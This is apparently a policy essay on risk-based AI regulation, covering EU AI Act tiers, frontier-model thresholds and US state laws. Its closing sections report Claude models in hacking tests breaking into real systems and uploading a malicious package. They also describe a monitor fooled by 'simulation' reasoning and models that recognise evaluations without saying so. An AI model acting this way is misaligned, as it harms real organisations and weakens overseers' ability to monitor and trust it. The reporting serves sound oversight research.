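The drafters may also have relied on the kind of law they knew. If so, the Act should resemble EU product law and fit badly where AI does not resemble a product. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to the EU's 2008 template for product laws. The best evidence of a bad fit is the treatment of general-purpose AI. A drafter looking for the most dangerous technology, or hoping to build a market in it, had good reason to cover models like GPT-3, which was already on sale, but the Commission left them out. According to Council minutes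 that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Someone who started from device law would reason this way, because a device's intended purpose decides its class.

Habit cannot explain everything in the AI Act. The Act includes a list of forbidden practices, though medical device law has no list of forbidden devices, and its chapter on AI models has no counterpart in the 2008 template. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, calls the Act an untested hybrid of two "compliance worlds" in Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act*. The bans owe more to the watchdog Paul describes and to the rights groups that had been demanding red lines since before the Act was drafted.

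## What do risk tiers miss or misjudge?

Most criticism of risk tiers is about the kind that comes from product law, in which legislators decide in advance which uses of a technology are dangerous. The AI Act attracts most of this criticism because other governments have borrowed from its lists.

### Severe, but how likely?

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, but its drafters chose the high-risk uses mostly by severity. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. Suppose a small life insurer's program overcharges two of its 2,000 customers by €100 a year, or €200 in total, while a motor insurer's program overcharges one in 20 of its million drivers by the same amount, or €5 million in total. Once the high-risk rules start, the life insurer's program will need risk management, logs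 and a conformity assessment, while the motor insurer will only have to train its staff.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, defend this way of choosing. They call the Act "severity-first" because legislators first pick out the uses where a mistake would hurt people badly. Probability comes in only later, mainly when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption. Ranking uses by expected risk instead, by adding up probability times severity for every possible harm, would require probabilities that nobody has for most AI. It could also give a low score to something disastrous but rare. And an official who began with the most likely harms might investigate autocorrect errors before software that ranks emergency calls.

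Their defence explains why the list began without probabilities, but the later documents do not supply them either. Gasiola and colleagues found that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor the guidelines it has issued since contain a method for calculating risk. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares the tiers to the three zones for nuclear risk from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but those zones, unlike the tiers, had figures attached.

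### A companion called Sam

The EU's high-risk list has never mentioned companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, though Replika has offered one since 2017. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son grew attached to one of them and killed himself. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle.

Suppose a company sells Europeans an AI companion that remembers their birthdays and messages them when they have been quiet. The Article 5 ban on exploiting people's weaknesses covers age, disability and poverty, but not loneliness. To use the ban on manipulation instead, an authority would have to show that the companion distorts its users' behaviour and that serious harm is likely, which is hard if the typical user just spends four hours a day talking to it.

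None of the eight areas in Annex III covers companionship either, but small changes could make Sam high-risk. If Sam judged users' moods from their voices, it would be an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists. Judging the same moods from typed messages would not count, because the legal definition requires biometric data. If the company advertised Sam as a treatment for depression rather than as a companion, Sam would be a medical device and would probably need an outside check, which would also make it high-risk.

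The remaining duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Sam's users already know this and still grow attached. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model may also have duties, but those are not specific to Sam.

Other laws still apply. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the danger to children, and it later fined the company €5 million. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) notes that general product safety rules are a "safety net" for AI outside the high-risk tier. But these laws mostly work after a product is on sale and somebody has noticed a problem. Under the AI Act, Sam's maker does not have to study the dangers beforehand, keep logs or report what goes wrong.

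### How the list can change

Under Article 7, before the Commission adds a use to one of the eight areas, it considers, among other things, how many people the system affects, what harm it has already done, and whether people can avoid it or undo its effects. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

Under Article 112 as adopted in 2024, the Commission reviews the list every year. It must also report by August 2028, then every four years, on whether the list needs new areas. Companionship is outside all eight areas, so the Commission cannot add Sam by itself. It would have to propose an amendment, and the original Act took more than three years to pass.

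Legislators can be quicker. The AI Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it, with a ban on sexual deepfakes that was not in the proposal. The ban was easier to pass because a bill was already going through Parliament and anyone could see the harm in a picture.

The Commission also relies partly on reports of harm when it decides whether to add a use to the list, but the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable models. A use that is not on the list therefore produces less of the evidence that could put it there. Philip Hampton wanted British inspectors to make a few random visits for much the same reason.

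### Small harms and many systems

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show that a probability means little until somebody says what event it describes. A 40 per cent chance of rain might mean that it will rain on four days out of ten like this one, or that it will rain for 40 per cent of today.

Suppose Sam gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A user who has three conversations a day has about a 1 per cent chance of receiving such advice within a year. If a million people use Sam that much, it gives dangerous advice about 11,000 times a year. The AI Act does not specify which of these figures to use when judging Sam's risk.

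Harms are even easier to miss when they add up across several systems. Suppose a good applicant with a gap in her CV applies to ten employers, each using a hiring tool with a one in five chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same tool, the chance is one in five. Each employer's risk assessment would look the same in both cases. British supervisors who scored banks one at a time before 2008 had the same problem.

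Some laws take account of a technology's combined effects. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess their effects on society, and the AI Act considers how many people use a general-purpose model. Hiring tools are too small to fall under either provision. The EU's database will list the tools, but private employers do not have to register which one they use, so an official could not easily find out that the same program had rejected an applicant at ten companies.

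### Numbers for unfairness

The CV tool described earlier put 16 of 200 men and 4 of 100 women in its top 20. Its provider could adjust it to pick 13 men and 7 women, or about 7 per cent of each. Kaminski describes two legal views of discrimination that would judge this change differently. On one view, the law should treat everyone the same, so adjusting scores by sex is discrimination. On the other, equal treatment can keep a disadvantaged group where it is, so leaving the scores alone is the problem. Both sides can use the percentages, but the percentages don't show which view is right. The lawsuit over Colorado's first AI act was partly about this disagreement.

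Kaminski also points to a rule requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" suited to each system's purpose. An engineer can set such a threshold for a car's brakes, but Kaminski asks how anybody could set one for harm to a person's dignity or autonomy.

Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that money is the wrong unit for free speech or democracy, and that the Commission said it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. But courts sometimes put a price on a right, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his personal data to the United States. Courts also regularly rule that one right outweighs another in a particular case, and with enough of these rulings, researchers could rank harms by severity.

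A ranking would help officials decide which systems to examine first, but it would not let them calculate risk. They might learn from it that wrongly deporting someone is worse than wrongly refusing them a loan, but not whether a one in 1,000 chance of the deportation is worse than a one in 20 chance of the refusal.

### Choosing your own tier

Kaminski warned in 2023 that the draft Act's tiers were probably too sharp and could cause "cliff effects". Complying costs thousands of euros for a system just above the line and almost nothing for one just below it. Article 6(3) lets the provider decide which side its product is on.

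Gasiola and colleagues call the likely result "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading of "risk" gives the lowest figure. Sam's maker could report the risk per conversation and omit the yearly total. A company could also benefit from testing very little, because it might report a probability of zero if 100 trials produce no harm. Mantel and Bryan's method for chemicals instead rewarded companies that tested more rats.

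Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would make it harder to hide an unfavorable estimate, but companies would have more paperwork and regulators would have to decide what to do when the estimates conflict.

A provider that exempts itself must give written reasons and register, and authorities can overrule the exemption and fine the provider for dodging the rules. But Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, argues that self-assessment undermines the legal certainty that a fixed list was supposed to give. Nobody knows how often companies will abuse the exemption, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

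### Can anyone classify real systems?

The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, ran the best-known test of the categories. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it tried to classify, under the drafts of the Act, more than 100 AI systems of the kind companies use in their own departments.

| Result | Share of systems |
|---|---|
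| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The high-risk share could be between 18 and 58 per cent, while the Commission had estimated 5 to 15 per cent for all AI. Some of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

These figures probably overstate the present confusion, because the study came out before the final text of Article 6(3) and before the Commission's draft guidelines, which include dozens of worked examples. The study also can't be used to estimate the high-risk share of AI in general. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), the systems classified by then came from an existing library of use cases, which is not a random sample. The initiative also hoped to persuade negotiators to make the rules more precise.

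People without legal training will often have to classify their own systems, but *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners, found no earlier empirical work on how they do it.

Researchers now use language models to help sort products into risk tiers. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* combined a language model with legal expertise and manual checks to classify the riskiest product of each of 628 German start-ups. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system on scenarios written for the purpose. The system found 88 per cent of the high-risk scenarios, and 82 per cent of its high-risk labels were correct. At those rates, it would miss 12 of every 100 high-risk products and wrongly flag about 19 others. It had more trouble separating "limited" from "minimal" risk, because the Act hardly defines either and a few keywords could change the label.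 That mistake matters less because both tiers carry light duties.

### Baggage from other fields

Kaminski uses "policy baggage" for the habits and problems that risk regulation brings with it from fields such as chemicals. One habit is to fix a technology so that people can use it, which she calls "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. For example, Annex III lists software that watches students for cheating during exams. Suppose a provider reduces the share of honest students its program wrongly accuses from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. At a university with 5,000 honest students, false accusations would fall from 150 to 50. But the provider never has to ask whether the university should be filming students in their bedrooms, or could set an essay instead.

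In Europe, someone else may have to ask that question. The AI Act's preamble states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, and under the GDPR the university must consider whether the filming is necessary. Kaminski's objection is stronger where a risk law is the only law that applies.

Risk regulation can also present political choices as technical ones, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". In the exam example, if a technical committee decides that 50 false accusations are tolerable, few students will notice that anyone made a choice. Averages can also hide choices. Risk analysts have often based their standards on an average adult, typically a white man, and these standards can protect people who differ from him less well. The exam software might accuse 1 per cent of students overall but 10 per cent of those with a nervous tic.

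Kaminski's complaint that risk rules usually compensate nobody applies here. If the exam software's provider breaks the high-risk rules, a student who lost her place will get none of the fine. She could sue under other laws, but she would have to prove what happened. Regulators can try consulting widely and revising the rules often to make up for what they would have learned from lawsuits, but Kaminski warns that the regulated industry may then capture the process.

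### Weighing the benefits

Ebers criticises the AI Act for weighing risks without properly weighing benefits. Suppose nurses in an emergency department overlook 30 of every 1,000 urgent patients and a program would overlook 20. If compliance costs delay the program by a year at a hospital that sees 5,000 urgent patients annually, 50 more patients will wait too long, and the provider's risk file will not include them.

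Some parts of the Act do account for benefits. Emotion recognition at work is illegal except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission must consider a system's benefits when it decides whether to add the system to Annex III. But the provider of a system already on the list cannot avoid the high-risk rules by showing that it does more good than harm, because the Article 6(3) exemption depends only on risk. Ebers is right about that part of the law. CCIA Europe, the trade association that supported his research, has used it to warn legislators elsewhere against copying the Act without careful thought.

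### Who decides what is acceptable?

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the draft wording of Article 9's rule on acceptable risk to medical device law. The draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Device law uses the same phrase but does not require makers to reduce risks so far that they worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. The AI Act's drafters left out that limit.

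The phrase had already caused trouble. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let device makers consider costs, roughly as Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" test does. The standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations. Notified bodies complained that nobody knew when a maker could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

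The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", but left out Parliament's wording that the remaining risk must be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Smuha doubts that providers should be the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable, because the people who would suffer the harm may see it very differently. She also notes that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. This could be read as letting a provider ignore a danger it cannot fix, or as keeping the product off the market.

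Harmonised standards should eventually help, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies are suited to the job. Members of these bodies are mostly technology insiders with little experience of human rights, and campaign groups often can't afford to take part. Following industry best practice would not solve the problem either. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, because it was worried about competition from OpenAI.

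They would prefer the British test of gross disproportion, with more guidance from regulators and more say for the people affected. Teichmann reads the final Act as already containing this test, but the Act doesn't mention gross disproportion, and the Commission rejected a similar reading for medical devices. Under this test, someone would still have to choose the figures, as HSE did.

### Four repairs and their price

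One repair would be to score each product in the setting where people use it. In 2024 Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a method that borrows from climate science, where risk depends on the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are to it, and how people respond. In a simple version, an assessor could give hazard, exposure and vulnerability 1, 2, 4 or 8 points each, multiply them, and call anything above 16 high-risk. Sam might score 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 for adults and 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 for teenagers. The teenage version would be high-risk even though companionship is not on the list.

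Multiplying scores also gives one alarming answer more weight than adding them does, as Canada's questionnaire does. But someone would have to score every product to find its tier, including the large majority that now need almost no work. If the company did the scoring, it could halve the result by arguing one factor down one step.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose copying aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions the system must cope with. For a car that brakes automatically, the conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and an ageing sensor. Testers would then feed the system thousands of slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. The system would pass if that limit were below the acceptable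 rate. The testers don't need to see inside the model, and anyone can repeat the test. The authority would also have to state publicly how much failure it accepts.

A smaller margin of error requires far more samples. Levy and Perl set the margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 23,000 samples for a margin of one in 100 with 99 per cent confidence. For a margin of one in a billion, the aviation figure they suggest for the brakes, it requires about 2.3 billion billion. A computer that checked a million images a second would need roughly 73,000 years. Other formulas need fewer samples, but they assume more about how the system behaves.

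The method also assumes that the system's scores follow a bell curve, which language models' scores often don't when users make typing errors. In one such test the method still estimated 94.44 per cent against a true 94.61 per cent, but there is no formal guarantee without the bell curve. Levy and Perl say that their method does not cover fairness, so it would suit brakes much better than job interviews, though their braking example is only a proof of concept.

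Kretschmer and colleagues would regulate what goes into an AI system, above all its data, because its possible harmful outputs are too varied to list. They criticised the draft Act for requiring data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which no real data set is. The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible". They also doubted that human oversight would catch much. If a system makes one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor checks 500 of them, the supervisor has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. But rules on data can be expensive to follow, because data goes out of date and a firm that has to keep collecting it and retraining large models may spend more than it gains.

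Their main proposal is to replace the high-risk tier with liability, while keeping some bans. Who pays would depend on whether the system keeps changing after release, and on whether outside events or someone's deliberate behaviour caused the problem with the data.

| Source of the problem | System released once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as a country changing its number plates | Developer | Developer |
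| Deliberate behaviour, such as people trying to trick the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer together |

If a car park's camera can't read a new style of number plate, the developer must fix it, but the car park bears the loss if drivers get in with fake plates. For a chatbot that learns from its users, both the developer and the company using it would have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer could not use a contract to shift that duty to its customers.

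Under this approach, companies would no longer need to guess their tier, and unforeseen uses would be covered from the first day. But Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge that large firms can bear legal risk more easily than small ones. The approach also brings back the problems of relying on lawsuits, and it works only if the result was unlawful. It may not be unlawful, for example, for an AI companion to make people dependent on it.

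An EU directive that governments must apply from 9 December 2026 requires makers of defective software, including AI, to pay for the injuries and property damage it causes, even if they were not careless. The directive does not cover discrimination. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a second proposal that would have helped people harmed by AI get evidence from companies and prove their case.

The American lawsuits against Character.AI suggest that liability can help push a company to protect users, but sometimes only after serious harm. In November 2025, facing several of these lawsuits and pressure from officials, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No risk tier had required this change, which came 21 months after the boy in Florida died.

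## Does the risk-based approach fit the dangers of frontier models?

Companies can often correct an AI product after it has hurt somebody, as Character.AI did. But correction may come too late for the dangers of frontier models that most worry governments. Somebody could use a model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and a model that acts by itself could escape its developer's control. Regulators have responded by combining the quantitative risk assessment of American chemical and nuclear agencies with the enterprise risk management that firms apply to themselves.

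### What benzene had

Risk regulation suited benzene fairly well, but regulators lack most of the same advantages with frontier models. Officials knew that benzene causes leukaemia. They could estimate how many workers would fall ill, and the total could not exceed the number exposed. After the Supreme Court's ruling, they had a risk tolerance of one in a thousand over a working life. If a limit was too lax, the harm built up slowly enough for somebody to tighten it.

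| What risk regulation needs | Biological attack with AI help | Cyberattack with AI help | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known hazard | Partly, since new models might help to design new germs | Mostly | Disputed, with the first small cases in 2026 |
| A probability that somebody can estimate | Hardly any past cases | Many past cases, which date quickly | No past catastrophe |
| A limit on the severity | None obvious | Large, but victims usually recover | None obvious |
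| An agreed tolerance | None | None | None |
| Time to react | Perhaps weeks | Hours to months | Unknown |

Of the dangers of frontier models, cyberattacks are the most like benzene. They happen every day, insurers keep records of them, and victims can usually restore their systems. NotPetya, one of the costliest so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. But the records are mostly of attacks by people, and the share of the work that AI models can do grows every few months.

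Biological attacks have been too rare to give a reliable estimate of the risk. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried for years to make biological weapons and failed, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. If a model could help a group like Aum correct its mistakes, this record would be a poor guide to future attacks. The possible damage has no obvious limit. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19, and an attacker might choose a deadlier germ.

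No government has announced what yearly chance of an AI catastrophe it would accept, and Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that defines acceptable risk in numbers. The British figures for nuclear power do not transfer easily, because they limit the risk to each individual. A yearly chance of death of one in a million is broadly acceptable for somebody living near a reactor. Applying the same limit to an event that would kill everyone in a country of 60 million would mean accepting a one in a million chance each year of losing the whole population.

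### One budget and five guesses

Suppose a health minister can fund only one of two programmes. The first would replace faulty hospital software that, according to good records, kills about 100 people a year. The second would prevent an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill 10 million people. The advisers' estimates of the epidemic's yearly probability differ by a factor of 10,000.

| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Which programme comes first? |
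|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | Hospital software |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | Hospital software |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Neither |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Epidemic |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Epidemic |

The lowest guess makes the software 100 times as important as the epidemic, and the highest guess reverses that ratio. If the minister averages the five guesses with equal weights, the epidemic would kill an expected 2,200 or so people a year and comes first, but nine-tenths of that figure comes from the highest guess alone. If the minister drops the two highest guesses, the average falls to 37 and the software comes first. The ranking depends on how much weight to give the guesses with the least evidence behind them, which better hospital records would not settle.

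The calculation also treats 10 million deaths in one year as no worse than 100 deaths a year for 100,000 years. Anyone who thinks a society might not recover from the sudden loss has a reason to favour precaution that the calculation leaves out.

Experts do disagree by about this much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that an engineered disease would wipe out humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 1 per cent among specialists and 0.01 per cent among forecasters. Individual answers varied more widely than the medians.

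In 2025 the institute asked experts a narrower question, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought no model would do this before 2030, but the institute then found that one of OpenAI's models already had.

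### Asking what a model can do

Developers have mostly stopped trying to estimate the probability of catastrophe before each release. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. The AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that need close examination, and capability thresholds are supposed to determine what happens after that examination.

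Suppose that 200 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and that one in 10,000 of them would succeed without help. There would be an attack about every 50 years on average. An AI model that raised the success rate to one in 1,000 would cut the interval to five years. If its safeguards kept nine out of ten of these people from getting help, the interval would be about 26 years.

A capability test measures only the change from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and only indirectly, because testers ask volunteers to write plans, not to grow a virus. Estimates of how many people try and how well the safeguards hold have to come from other sources.

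A risk threshold would instead limit the risk of harm itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they concern the harm directly, but that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough to base each release on it. They recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to work out capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those for decisions.

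In the example, a government might tolerate one attack every 40 years. Safeguards that stop nine people out of ten would then allow a model to raise the success rate to about one in 2,900, so a model that raised it to one in 1,000 would need stronger safeguards. But if 2,000 people try each year instead of 200, an attack would be expected every five years even without the model. The capability threshold, though it looks technical, therefore depends on a guess about how many people want to make a weapon.

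In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, asked two groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The group that used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the group that had only the internet. Anthropic could not tell from its risk assessment whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. The precautionary decision therefore still depended on a risk assessment.

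### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU built capability thresholds into the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A signatory that is about to release a model with a talent for finding flaws in software would go through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
2. It identifies the risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
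3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, describing how an attack might unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be in words.
4. It compares the result with tiers that it has already defined, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help".
5. It adds safeguards against misuse, and security against anyone who might steal the model.
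6. It decides whether to go ahead, and reports its reasons to the AI Office.
7. It keeps watching after release and reports serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Under the Code's fourth commitment, signatories use this comparison to decide "whether or not to proceed" with development, sale or use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk is acceptable. It considers the timing more important, because a company that has to set measurable tiers beforehand cannot quietly relax them when a release date approaches. That is an improvement on ISO 31000, the corporate standard that lets a firm set its tolerance whenever it likes. But a company can still amend its framework if it explains the change, and two competitors could set different tiers for the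 same ability and both comply.

### Company promises and state laws

Companies had begun to write such frameworks before anyone required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep below that point. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a "high" level for models that make known routes to severe harm easier and a "critical" level for models that open new ones. A model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses a similar list of "critical capability levels".

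These promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its policy a commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. A company that pauses alone may reduce its own contribution to the danger without reducing the total danger much. This is a fair argument against pausing alone, but it means the threshold no longer constrains the company in the situation it was written for.

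California and New York have turned parts of these frameworks into law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition sets no numerical threshold for probability.

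New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace that prohibition with rules modelled on California's.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers |
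| Who sets the thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Permission before release? | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Commission has had enforcement powers since August | In force since January | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

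One document can meet much of all three. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a sample framework that draws on the Code and marks the parts that come from SB 53. In both American states, a company that publishes a framework and ignores it breaks the law, so the statutes make the company's promises legally binding without changing their content.

California's duty to report "critical safety incidents" is narrower than the term suggests. A loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the incident fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a company's database and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not qualify.

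### Fault trees for an opponent who thinks

Some researchers want to restore the missing probabilities by adapting methods from nuclear engineering. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace how a model's abilities, knowledge and connections to other systems could lead to harm, then assign each path a band of likelihood and severity. In the same year, a team that included the French non-profit SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model separates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does, so that experts can estimate how AI changes each one. Separate estimates are more informative than a single guess, and they show where the experts disagree.

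Fault-tree calculations assume that failures happen by chance. Suppose a model wrongly helps with one dangerous request in 20, a monitor misses one such answer in ten, and checks on customers' accounts miss one suspicious user in ten. If the failures are independent, one request in 2,000 gets past all three. But an attacker can keep rewording a request, and after 2,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The one-in-20 figure may be too low. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a harmful request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. They exclude deliberate attacks from the failure rates they propose to certify, which is reasonable for a car's brakes but leaves out most of the risks in the Code.

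Safeguards around AI can also share a cause of failure, as pumps in a flooded reactor do. After an attack by one of its own models, Anthropic tested whether another AI model that reviews records for dangerous behaviour would have caught it. The reviewing model flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it also read the attacker's written reasoning, which claimed that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers removed that reasoning, the share rose to about half. Because the same bad reasoning accompanied the attack and disabled a check on it, an assessor who multiplied the two failure rates as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the risk.

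### The summer the tests escaped

That attack was one of four that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. Its staff had given several Claude models hacking exercises, with a fictional target and a hidden piece of data to steal. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside company that built the exercises had left it on by mistake. The models broke into real organisations' systems.

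In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the exercise covered it. A research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, got the answer wrong, and stopped when it found its mistake.

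The incidents expose weaknesses in pre-release risk assessment. Anthropic had audited its models before release, but wrote that the audits "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that reward a model for accepting failure and respecting limits. The version without those tasks behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, so the tests were a weak basis for judging either version acceptable. Anthropic released the version without the tasks because staff found it more useful, and now considers this a mistake.

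A model's own account of its behavior was also poor evidence. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the attacks mostly to models mistaking the internet for a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun the incidents and found that making the surroundings look more real did little to stop Mythos 5 until the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

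Detection was also slow. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It then found the first three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, which dated from January. Regulators who rely on incident reports would have heard nothing about the fourth for seven months, because the company did not know about it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident in July 2026. It had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked,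 that attacking would harm real people. Interviewing a model therefore cannot replace observing its behaviour.

These events give three very different rates. Six of the roughly 141,000 test records in Anthropic's first search contained a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise the rate was about one in five. In a replica that Anthropic built to tempt the model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, nearly 19,000 times the lowest rate. The figures measure different things, since most of the 141,000 records offered little opportunity for a break-in, and none of them is the chance that a customer's copy will do something similar. But an official who asked for a single risk figure could honestly be given any of the three.

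The same evidence is somewhat reassuring. Newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs of the replica, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts by the models to hide their actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where its normal safeguards would also be on.

### When the model suspects a test

In December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), about the tests it runs before companies release their models. One result concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 96 per cent of the runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

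A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, but the figure still greatly weakens the evidence from a clean result. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no harmful behaviour. If the model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harmful behaviour under those conditions is below 0.3 per cent. If suspicion might change its behaviour, only the 40 runs without suspicion are a fair sample, and the limit rises to about 7 per cent. Mantel and Bryan would have recognised the problem of too few rats, but running more tests doesn't help much here because 96 of every 100 are unusable.

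Testers may also be unable to pick out the 40. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. An earlier model identified them 72 per cent of the time and mentioned it in 11 per cent of interactions.

The summer's incidents suggest that models can behave worse when they suspect they are being tested, so tests don't always make them look safer than they are. Mythos 5 excused its attacks by claiming to be in a simulation. The newer Claude models took harmful actions in Anthropic's replica only after stating, correctly, that it was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models give invalid reasons for believing they are in one.

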